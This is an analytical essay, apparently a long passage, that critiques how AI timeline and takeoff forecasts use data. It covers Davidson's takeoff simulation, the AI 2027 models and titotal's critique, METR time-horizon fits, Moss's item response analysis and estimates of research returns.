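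Rejecting impossible draws is a legitimate way to apply Bayes' rule when the likelihood is either 0 or 1. But when a draw failed, the simulation kept its training requirement and redrew only the other inputs until the contradiction disappeared. Write A for the observation that AI cannot yet do this much, and φ for all inputs other than R. The simulation then samples from

p(R) × p(φ | R, A)

whereas a full update would sample from

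p(R) × P(A | R) × p(φ | R, A) / P(A)

P(A | R) is the share of draws that survive at a given training requirement. Without this factor, a requirement keeps its full probability even if most of the gaps that go with it are impossible.

A rough estimate of the effect assumes that the gap ranges from 1 to 8 OOM with a center of 4, ignores the correlations, and applies only the 1% limit to a largest run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On the model's curve, 1% of tasks lies about 1.47 gaps below AGI. With a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap can be as large as 7.8 OOM, and 98% of draws satisfy the limit. With 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap must be below about 3.8 OOM, and only 46% satisfy it. A full update would therefore roughly halve the odds of 10³⁰ relative to 10³⁶, whereas Davidson's procedure leaves them unchanged. The true difference would be smaller because low requirements are correlated with small gaps.

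Davidson did not revise the probabilities of different training requirements because Cotra had already adjusted them for the absence of transformative AI, and he didn't want to count the same evidence twice. His concern is valid for the lowest requirements. But Cotra's adjustment did not reduce the probability of requirements above 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁸ after Davidson added an order of magnitude. The absence of AI that can do 1% of the economy is also stronger evidence than the absence of AI that can transform it. For requirements around 10³⁰ FLOP, this absence was mostly new evidence, and the simulation did not use it to revise their probability.

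So the model did update on what AI could not yet do, but only for some of its inputs. Because the update left the training requirement unchanged, most contradictions could be resolved only by shrinking the gap, and the median gap fell from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Evidence of AI's limits therefore shortened the median predicted takeoff from about 5 years to 4. A full update would also have shifted probability toward high training requirements, where large gaps remain possible, and would have offset part of that change.

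### Results, and an adjustment by eye

Accounting for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy lowered the median by about another year. The second column below shows the results of the 10,000 simulations, and the third shows the probabilities Davidson ultimately endorsed.

| Percentile | Simulated takeoff (years) | Davidson's own view (years) |
|---|---|---|
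| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated figures include only the runs in which AI could automate all cognitive tasks by 2100, which excludes between 10% and 20% of runs. The excluded runs probably combine high training requirements with slow progress, so leaving them out makes takeoff look faster than it is across all runs.

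The median date for full automation was 2043, ten years earlier than the corresponding median in Cotra's report. Epoch AI repeated the simulation with a different judgment about one input, lowering the median training requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³¹. The median date moved to 2034, and the median takeoff fell to 1.7 years.

Davidson wrote that he "eye-ball adjusted" the results for what the model leaves out. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump. He also made takeoff about 30% longer overall to allow for delays in gathering data, deploying AI and moving workers to new tasks. Applying those two changes literally to the simulated distribution gives a median of about 3 years, as in his table, but a 90th percentile of only 15 or 16 years. His 90th percentile of 20 must include a further allowance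 for slow takeoffs that he did not quantify. He described his probabilities as "massively in flux." He adjusted only the output and left the distributions for the gap, the research returns and the training requirement unchanged.

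## Are newer models fitted to data?

By the spring of 2025, forecasters had data that Cotra and Davidson had lacked. METR, a research organization that measures AI capabilities, had estimated the time horizons of AI systems released since 2019. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR fitted an exponential curve to these estimates and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. Several newer forecasting models start from that trend, but it determines only part of what they predict.

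### The timelines forecast behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explained the modeling behind the scenario's early dates. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder, a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but 30 times faster and cheaply enough for the company to run 30 copies per human engineer.

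The simpler of their two models extends METR's trend. It starts at 15 minutes, the 80% time horizon METR had measured for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For the doubling time, they chose a median of 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. In METR's data, the horizon had doubled every 7 months over the whole period since 2019 and every 3.5 months since 2024. On another coding benchmark, it had doubled every 2.5 months. They therefore had to judge how to weigh three measured trends. They had much less evidence about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of work, with an interval from one month to 1,200 years, and Jurkovic's median was six weeks.

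They also had to choose the shape of the curve. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth and 45% on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The remaining 10% went to growth that slows down.) If the first doubling takes T₀ and each later one takes r times as long as its predecessor, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The forecast uses a 2,000-hour work-year, so going from 15 minutes to 10 years takes log₂(80,000), or about 16.3 doublings. At a constant 4.5 months each, they take 73 months, compared with 37 months if r = 0.9. The superexponential curve therefore roughly halves the time, before the simulation adds any speedup from AI doing part of the research. Lifland and Jurkovic cited METR's faster recent trend as evidence for this curve but acknowledged that it rested on few data points.

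Their second model, "benchmarks and gaps," to which Lifland gave more weight, contains the forecast's clearest case of curve fitting. It begins with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from METR. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted the record scores over time with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The record at the time was about 0.6. They assumed a ceiling of about 2.0 and defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could achieve in eight hours. The fitted curve reached 1.5 during 2026.

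The simulation doesn't use that date. Each forecaster entered a separate distribution for saturation. Lifland's 80% interval runs from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

After saturation, an AI system has to cross several gaps to become a superhuman coder, such as learning to handle large codebases and to work without test scores to guide it. The forecasters estimated each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. Without the time-horizon gap, the medians add up to about 17 months for Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

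Some of these estimates begin with a measurement. For the gap in feedback, Lifland considered how much AI systems gain on RE-Bench when they can make several attempts and keep the best. He guessed that removing this help would set the systems back 1 to 18 months. He multiplied that by 2 to 10 because real work is harder to evaluate, then took 10 to 50% of the result because earlier progress would already have closed much of the gap. He asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, and kept its answer of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. Combining the ranges as independent 80% intervals on a logarithmic scale gives about 0.7 to 27 months.

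The simulation adds up the gaps, speeds up progress as AI takes over more of the research, and subtracts a little because companies have better systems internally than they release. The median for a superhuman coder was 2027 with Jurkovic's inputs, 2028 with Lifland's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. The forecasters then adjusted for factors outside both models, such as geopolitics, and arrived at 2028, 2030 and 2033. The forecast draws on measured trends at several points, but each time a forecaster applies judgment before the number enters the simulation or the final answer.

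### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism came in June 2025 from titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The main complaint was that Lifland and Jurkovic had not validated the model on past data. A model of how AI improves should also describe how it improved between 2019 and 2025, so titotal ran the simpler model backwards from its starting point using Jurkovic's median inputs. The superexponential curve fit METR's earlier measurements badly, and the exponential curve fit them better but still not well.

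The backward run also implied that AI research was moving about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. This contradicted Jurkovic's own estimate that AI tools were speeding up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

titotal also objected to the superexponential curve itself. With r = 0.9, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first, or 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite before the end of 2029 wherever it starts. Someone on Reddit changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder moved only to 2035.

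The RE-Bench curve did no better. When titotal fitted the ceiling along with the other inputs, the fit implied that AI had already nearly reached its maximum score. Lifland and Jurkovic had reported that the assumed ceiling hardly mattered, but they had only tried values around 2.0. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach their threshold of 1.5.

Better fitting might not have improved the long-run forecast much. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both followed the points closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that could be defended with a plausible argument for ignoring some of the data, and calculated when each would reach the horizons that Jurkovic and Lifland required.

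| Curve | Assumption | Six weeks | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster superexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 superexponential | Jurkovic's median inputs | Mid-2026 | Late 2026 |
| New exponential | The pace since 2024 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | A simple curve through all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's exponential | The pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
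| Logistic | The horizon levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

titotal endorsed none of these curves and did not consider them equally likely. Their purpose was to show how little the data constrain the answer.

The two main objections have different consequences for Bayesian fitting. Curves that match the data about equally well keep their relative weights, so the fitted forecast stays almost as wide as the unfitted one. But a curve that matches the data poorly loses weight, so fitting could have reduced the 40% that Jurkovic gave to the superexponential case as the code implemented it. It still would not have shown which of the remaining curves to believe. Even that reduction depends on how much error the modeler allows in the earliest measurements, which several of the six stories leave out.

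### The reply, and a bug that reversed the fit

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025) agrees that many curves fit the data, but argues that a flawed model combined with intuition is still better than intuition alone. It attributes the model's poor results when run backward mostly to a programming error in how the model calculates AI's speedup of research.

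In Lifland's median case, AI multiplies the speed of software research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the code used the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the part above 1, which gives

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

The published code therefore overstated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder. When run backwards in time, it also gave a multiplier below 1, which would mean that AI had once slowed research down. Correcting the error made the median date 9 months later.

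The correction also changed which curve matched METR's past data. The exponential curve had fitted fairly well and the superexponential one poorly, but after the correction the superexponential curve fitted well and the exponential one missed the three earliest points. The AI Futures Project called the good fit largely luck and said that running the model backward before publication would have exposed the mistake. The curve shape implied by the measurements depends on how much AI was already speeding up research, so a fit has to estimate both together.

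Lifland's case for superexponential growth relies more on conceptual arguments than on METR's recent data, which he agreed were weak evidence. His first argument starts from the definition of a time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. If an AI system is so much better than human programmers that it succeeds at least 80% of the time on tasks of any length, its 80% time horizon is infinite. If developers can build such a system with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must eventually grow faster than any exponential, because an exponential never reaches infinity.

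The second argument is that longer tasks depend on different skills. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly requires more specialized knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly requires planning, breaking work into parts and correcting mistakes, skills that a system uses repeatedly within a long task. Lifland expects progress in such closely related skills to come more suddenly, so later doublings should need less additional compute.

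The first argument is strong if one accepts that AI will surpass people at coding tasks of every length. Lifland considers it possible, though less likely, that AI would succeed less than 80% of the time on extremely long tasks, which would keep the horizon finite. Even if the horizon becomes infinite, the argument doesn't establish when growth starts to become faster than exponential. Lifland acknowledged that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the horizon becomes infinite, though he expects the acceleration to be noticeable earlier.

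He chose the rate of acceleration by estimating how hard various doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as much effort as the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. He settled on 0.92 for the next model, partly because 0.7 matched the past poorly, so he made rough use of data to reject a value that intuition had suggested. The choice matters a lot, because raising the factor from 0.90 to 0.92 increases the effort needed to reach an infinite horizon by a quarter.

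Lifland also responded to the 15-nanosecond test, arguing that someone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable AI already is. His argument implies that the prior should link the two inputs. The original simulation held the starting horizon fixed and drew the doubling time separately, so a user who changed one had to remember to change the other. Fitting both inputs jointly to past horizons would produce such a link automatically.

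Corrections moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. An update in May 2025 added 18 months, mostly by treating diminishing returns to research more carefully, and fixing the bug added the other 9. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Almost none of this change came from new measurements of AI. The authors also added a disclaimer to the original forecast stating that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment."

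### What METR's trend determines in the AI Futures Model

In the last days of 2025, the AI Futures Project published a replacement, the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which covers both timelines and takeoff. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, and it no longer includes the RE-Bench stage. The simulation starts in 2012, so the group can compare each run with the past, and it used such comparisons to choose some of the inputs.

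METR's trend provides the starting horizon and the recent pace of growth. The model relates the time horizon to effective compute and extends that relationship until the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. This replaces the brain comparison that Cotra and Davidson used to estimate the training requirement. It is a gain in evidence because anyone can check a forecast of next year's time horizon against next year's measurement, which nobody can do for the number of FLOP equivalent to a synapse firing.

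But no measurement shows how long the horizon must be before AI can replace a coding staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project with Lifland, wrote that he did not know whether a horizon of one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. The rate at which doublings get easier is also a judgment. The authors describe only some inputs as "grounded in empirical data" and the rest as "intuitive guesses."

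Kokotajlo reported how two of these choices affect his forecast. With his other inputs unchanged, switching from superexponential to exponential growth delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Assuming that the faster pace since 2024 continues, with a doubling about every four months, moves the exponential forecast from 2034 to 2030. METR's data are relevant to both choices but are compatible with forecasts several years apart.

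The takeoff part has less data behind it. Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends on what the authors call research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. They estimated how fast AI gains this ability from how quickly it has progressed through the human range on various other measures, which is real but indirect evidence. In the median case, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the previous one if taste were the only thing improving. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get faster. Kokotajlo expected little new evidence about takeoff within a year and thought that disagreements over how to model it mattered more than data on particular inputs.

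The authors also linked some inputs by hand. For example, they specified that if coding ability improves quickly in a simulation, research taste should tend to improve quickly too. As in Davidson's simulation, the strength of these links was chosen by judgment.

### New data or new opinions?

With Lifland's inputs, the new model puts the superhuman coder up to five years later than the AI 2027 model did. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference, which comes from comparing single runs with median inputs and superexponential growth.

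| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder | About 2 years |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Compute for experiments as a limit on research | About 1 year |
| Revised inputs, mostly for the time horizon | About 1 year |

Of the remaining year, 0.6 came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. That 0.6, or 12% of the total, is the only part of the breakdown attributed directly to new measurements. The projections for compute and staff may also draw on recent data, but they are still projections. The authors think better modeling changed their views more than new evidence did.

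Kokotajlo's update in early 2026 went the other way. He moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and partly because he cut the time horizon required for that milestone from three years to one. The second change is a judgment. It removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which shortens the forecast by about 9 months if each doubling takes 5.5 months and by about 6 if each takes 4. The effect is smaller if later doublings get easier. The median moved by roughly a year and a half, so the lower requirement probably explains at most half of the change. A slowdown in compute growth would make the last doublings longer and increase that share.

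Both authors also adjust the model's output. In December 2025 the simulation with Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within three years after that from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip production and of the wider economy. As in Davidson's report, these adjustments make the published probabilities depend less directly on data than the simulation's output does.

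### A smaller model and an economic one

Thomas Kwa considered the AI Futures Model too complex and too sensitive to the shape of the time horizon curve. By his count it has 33 inputs, and varying the one for acceleration could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His alternative, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight inputs and does not use time horizons. The share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-shaped curve:

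f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

C is physical compute, S is software efficiency, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. σ converts any number to a share between 0 and 1, and v determines how quickly automation rises as effective compute grows. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

He described the inputs as "basically educated guesses," which he took from other timeline models and from asking around. Some of the agreement between his forecast and those models' forecasts may therefore come from shared opinions. He wanted to test the model on data from before 2026 but thought this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

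The year 2025 could still provide a limited test. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers found AI could automate 20% of tasks at the start of that year and 37.5% at the end. The natural logarithm of the odds would have risen by 0.88. With software efficiency growing fivefold and compute 2.6-fold, effective compute would have grown 13-fold, so its logarithm would have risen by 2.6. Dividing 0.88 by 2.6 gives v ≈ 0.34, or 1/v ≈ 2.9, which is near the middle of Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. If the starting share had been 30%, 1/v would be about 7.6, far outside his range. He found that v was one of the two inputs with the most influence on the date, so even two good measurements could change the forecast substantially.

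Epoch AI's GATE model makes investment part of the calculation. According to Epoch AI, spending on research raises the efficiency of both hardware and software, and a steep adjustment cost makes it expensive to produce many chips quickly. GATE is much like Davidson's model in this respect.

Economists usually calibrate models of this kind by taking input values from earlier studies or choosing values that make the model reproduce selected facts. They don't calculate a likelihood for all the data. Calibration can connect costs and growth rates to evidence, but today's economy provides little information about how much compute full automation would need. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE uses the same method for that input as the biological anchors report. GATE's median inputs give AGI in 2034.

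Updating a model's inputs one at a time, without fitting them jointly, can still move its forecast by roughly a decade. With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model gave AGI in about 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, updating only those growth rates moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The models by their use of data

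| Model | Set by judgment | Estimated from its own data | Adjusted by hand | Fitted jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Horizon length, anchor weights | Price of compute, scaling law | Low training requirements, algorithmic progress | No |
| Full Takeoff Model | Effective FLOP gap, future investment | Returns to hardware research | Software returns, final probabilities | Partly: rejects impossible draws but keeps the training requirement |
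| AI 2027, time horizon | Required horizon, shape of the curve | Starting horizon | Doubling time | No |
| AI 2027, benchmarks and gaps | Most gaps | RE-Bench curve | Saturation date | No |
| AI Futures Model | Required horizon, rate of acceleration | Starting horizon, recent pace | Inputs chosen with the help of past runs, final probabilities | Partly at most: authors compare whole runs with the past |
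| Kwa's model | Most inputs | Near-term growth of compute | – | No |
| GATE | Training requirement, as in biological anchors | Economic inputs, through calibration | – | Calibration in place of a likelihood |
| METR's exponential trend | Horizon that counts as a milestone | – | – | Yes, for the level and growth rate of past horizons |

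## Are the data too scarce to fit?

METR's exponential trend is the one forecast so far that comes from fitting past observations as a whole, and it has only two parameters, a level and a growth rate. Most timeline models have many more inputs, and a defender of forward simulation can reasonably ask what data they could be fitted to. Few companies can afford to train frontier AI systems, so there are few systems to measure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's results using 26 systems, while Kwa counted 33 inputs in the AI Futures Model. The measurements are also noisy. METR (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The series begins only in 2019. When a model has more unknowns than data points, ordinary curve fitting has no unique answer, and it can seem more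 honest to state a distribution for each input without fitting it to data.

That is a fair description of the data, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Bayes' rule works with more unknowns than observations, because the prior supplies whatever the observations do not. Take the growth rate g in the toy model, with its prior of normal(0.5, 0.2). Suppose an analyst measures growth in a single year, gets 0.7 OOM, and knows that such measurements have a standard error of 0.4. For bell curves, the inverse variances add:

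1/σ² = 1/0.2² + 1/0.4² = 31.25, so σ ≈ 0.18

The center moves from 0.5 to 0.54, and the central date for the milestone moves from 2040 to about 2038. The posterior is close to the prior, as it should be after one weak measurement, and a modeler who skipped the calculation would lose little. Five such measurements averaging 0.7 would move the center to 0.61 and the date to 2036. Scarce data make the prior matter more, but modelers can still fit to them.

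### Few observations or uninformative ones?

Suppose next that the analyst collects a million measurements and learns that g is exactly 0.5. The standard deviation of the date falls from 11.3 years to 8 and then stays there, because nobody has learned anything about the training requirement R. Growth measurements are no longer scarce, but R is not identifiable from them. In general, if the likelihood p(y | θ) is the same for every value of θ that the prior allows, it cancels out of Bayes' rule and leaves

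p(θ | y) = p(θ)

More data of the same kind cure scarcity. They do nothing about a flat likelihood.

METR's dataset contains less information about AI progress than its size suggests. Its 228 tasks and 26 systems form up to 5,928 pairs, and METR usually has each system attempt each task six to eight times, which could give tens of thousands of passes and failures. But the repeated attempts add little, because a system usually passes every attempt at a task or fails every one. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this would happen on about 60% of tasks if the attempts were independent, but it happens on 83%. Each system also contributes only one release date to estimates of how AI improves over time, however many tasks it attempts.

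### Moss's four trends

The most direct test of what these data can settle comes from Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. METR estimates each system's horizon first and fits the trend afterwards. Moss instead estimated everything at once with a two-parameter item response model, which educational testers have used since the 1960s to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty:

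P(success) = σ(dᵢ × (abilityⱼ − difficultyᵢ))

Here σ again converts any number to a probability, j is an AI system, i is a task, and dᵢ describes how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people take to do the task, and includes a random term for each task. Ability follows a trend in the release date, and includes a random term for each system because two systems released on the same day can differ in ability. Moss fitted the model in Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, to results for systems up to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025.

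Moss then repeated the fit with four shapes for the trend. In the linear trend, ability rises in a straight line, so the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic trend accelerates, the power law can accelerate or slow down, and the saturating trend levels off. All four fit the past data about equally well. Their scores for predicting results left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss did not consider meaningful, and their predicted probabilities had nearly the same average squared error. The table shows when each trend reaches a 50% time horizon of one month and of 125 years. Moss took the 125-year figure from the AI Futures Project as a possible requirement for automating coding.

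| Trend in ability | One month (mean) | 125 years (mean) | 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | – |

The linear and quadratic trends give dates 10 months apart for the nearer threshold and 31 months apart for the farther one. As with titotal's curves, when trends fit about equally well, the data leave their prior odds roughly unchanged. Someone who starts with 90% on the linear trend and 10% on the quadratic gets a mean date of about April 2032 for the 125-year horizon, while someone with the opposite weights gets about March 2030. Their mean dates are about two years apart even if they agree about the result of every attempt at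 every task.

Moss also tried a model with a finite-time singularity, in which ability becomes infinite on a date that the fit estimates. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. Moss had let AI coding tools choose the priors and judged those priors reasonable, so the fitted date mostly reflects an assumption the tools chose.

The fit did narrow the doubling time of the time horizon, which is 4.3 months under the linear trend, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1. The power law allowed for slower-than-exponential growth, but the data did not support it. (The saturating curve fits about as well as the others, so a future slowdown remains possible.) METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, for systems released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line, on which the horizon gains the same number of minutes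 every year, or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. But METR also says nobody can estimate a ceiling yet, because the left half of an S-curve looks like an exponential and small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

### Why the growth rate is easier than the shape

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how the same data can determine the growth rate well and the curvature badly. Let the logarithm of the time horizon, counted in doublings, be

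h(x) = a + bx + cx²

where x is the number of years from the middle of the data. Suppose 16 systems come out at equal intervals over three years and scatter around the curve by half a doubling. By the usual formulas for fitting a curve, the standard error of b is about 0.14 doublings a year, and that of c is about 0.17 doublings per year squared. They look similar. Five years from the middle of the data, however, the error in b shifts the forecast by about 0.7 doublings, or a factor of 1.6, while the error in c shifts it by about 4 doublings, or a factor of 16.

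Evidence about curvature comes mainly from the length of the series, so it accumulates slowly. Releasing four times as many systems in the same three years would roughly halve the error in c, while three more years of releases at the original rate would cut it by about four fifths. A longer series does bring the risk that the process has changed along the way. Testing each system on more tasks would not help much, because part of the scatter is a real difference between systems.

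The scarcity argument is partly right about the shape of the trend. A forward simulation that draws the shape from a prior will give about the same answer as a joint fit, because the fit leaves that prior nearly unchanged. But Moss had to do the fit to learn this, and the fit also produced a tight estimate of the doubling time. A modeler who doesn't write down a likelihood can't tell which inputs the data don't constrain.

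### How long the tasks take people

Moss warned that all these intervals are too narrow, because the model treats the human time for each task as known. METR usually has only a few successful human attempts at a task and uses the geometric mean of their times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In a note for METR, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with the organization, estimated that about 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and about 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of 4.

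*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the results. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, and the intervals for individual horizons widened by only 14%. A systematic error would matter more. If all the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

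These results are consistent, because multiplying every human time by the same factor multiplies every horizon by that factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The doubling time can change only if the factor varies with task length, which ErnestScribbler could not test. For example, METR may have found more skilled people for its harder tasks. In a note for METR, Kwa reports a similar concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham. Most of the long tasks have no human measurements, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort how much AI appears to have accelerated in 2025. Acceleration is also the difference between Moss's linear and quadratic trends.

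Kwa and Barry both replied to Moss, and most of the exchange concerned 80% time horizons. Moss had claimed that METR's estimates of these were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty, and Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. A system might therefore succeed on 80% of attempts at a task of average difficulty but succeed far less often on a random task of the same length. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Moss's model gave 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes for random ones.

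Kwa answered that METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, easy and hard alike, so its figure is closer to the one for random tasks. Moss accepted that equating METR's method with the average-difficulty version was wrong, but not that the method captures the random-task version. Barry agreed with Moss's definition, but his Bayesian model gave 80% horizons for recent systems about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's were much shorter than METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had pooled tasks that people had completed with tasks whose length somebody had guessed, which made errors in the guesses look like real differences in difficulty.

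Three competent analyses of closely related data disagree about this quantity by a factor of ten or more. The effect on dates is smaller. Switching from average to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon at 80% success by 20 months under the linear trend and by 10 months under the quadratic. Kwa also pointed out that Moss had used only the newer results, although METR has data back to 2019. When Moss added the older systems, the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

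### The thin end of the suite

In January 2026 METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The problem here was scarce data, and adding long tasks reduced it. Even so, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks. The new task set also changed earlier estimates. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

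For the strongest systems, a handful of tasks can determine the result. Barry's note for METR gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. When he removed the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, it fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes, almost entirely because the system had done very well on a few RE-Bench tasks. The horizon also fell, to 9 hours, when he changed the data so that the system succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, even though this made its record strictly better. The original curve had to slope gently to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks, so it fell to 50% success at a longer task length. No task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours, so there was little data beyond that point to constrain the curve. Other reasonable curves moved the estimate by a factor of about 1.5, mostly within METR's already wide interval, and Barry thought the choice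 of tasks mattered more than the choice of curve.

By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on tasks that call for judgment. AI systems had also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. In METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the rest of the title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

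Longer tasks reduce the noise at the top of the range, but a 125-year horizon was at least 13 doublings beyond the longest task in the earlier suite. Extrapolating that far requires assuming that AI difficulty keeps rising with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian estimated this relationship and found it roughly straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that longer tasks will follow the straight line either. Even someone who knew the exact future path of AI ability would still have to judge how hard a century-long task is, and it is not obvious what such a task would be. Kwa notes that METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

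### Research returns

Takeoff models also depend on r, the return to software research, which Davidson set at 1.25. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Ho and Whitfill later used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI, and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. It cautions that this evidence rests on limited data and stylized assumptions.

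All of those central estimates are above 1, the threshold for progress to keep accelerating once AI does the research, but they imply quite different takeoffs. If AI does all the research, the amount of research grows in proportion to software efficiency, and computing power is not a limit, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. That factor is 0.89 for r = 1.2 and 0.72 for r = 1.9. An infinite series of doublings would therefore take 9.2 times as long as the first doubling if r = 1.2, and 3.6 times as long if r = 1.9.

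More history might narrow r, but steady growth can't separate the two effects that r combines. A common equation in growth economics is

g(S) = m × Lᵏ × S⁻ᵇ

where S is software efficiency, L is research labor and m is a constant. The exponent k describes how much a larger workforce speeds up progress right away, and b how much harder progress becomes as software improves. If L and S have both grown at constant rates, then k × g(L) must equal b × g(S), so the record reveals only the ratio r = k/b. An economist could explain it equally well with k = 1 and b = 0.8 or with k = 0.5 and b = 0.4, since both give 1.25. Now let AI suddenly multiply research labor by ten. Progress becomes 10 times faster at first in one case and 3.2 times faster in the other. Another decade of steady growth would not help to choose between them, while a few abrupt changes in the number of researchers might.

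### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI could supply a great deal of research labor long before anyone builds enough chips to match. Whether that labor would speed up progress depends on the elasticity of substitution between labor and the compute used for experiments. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and extra labor can largely make up for the shortage of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the shortage holds research back.

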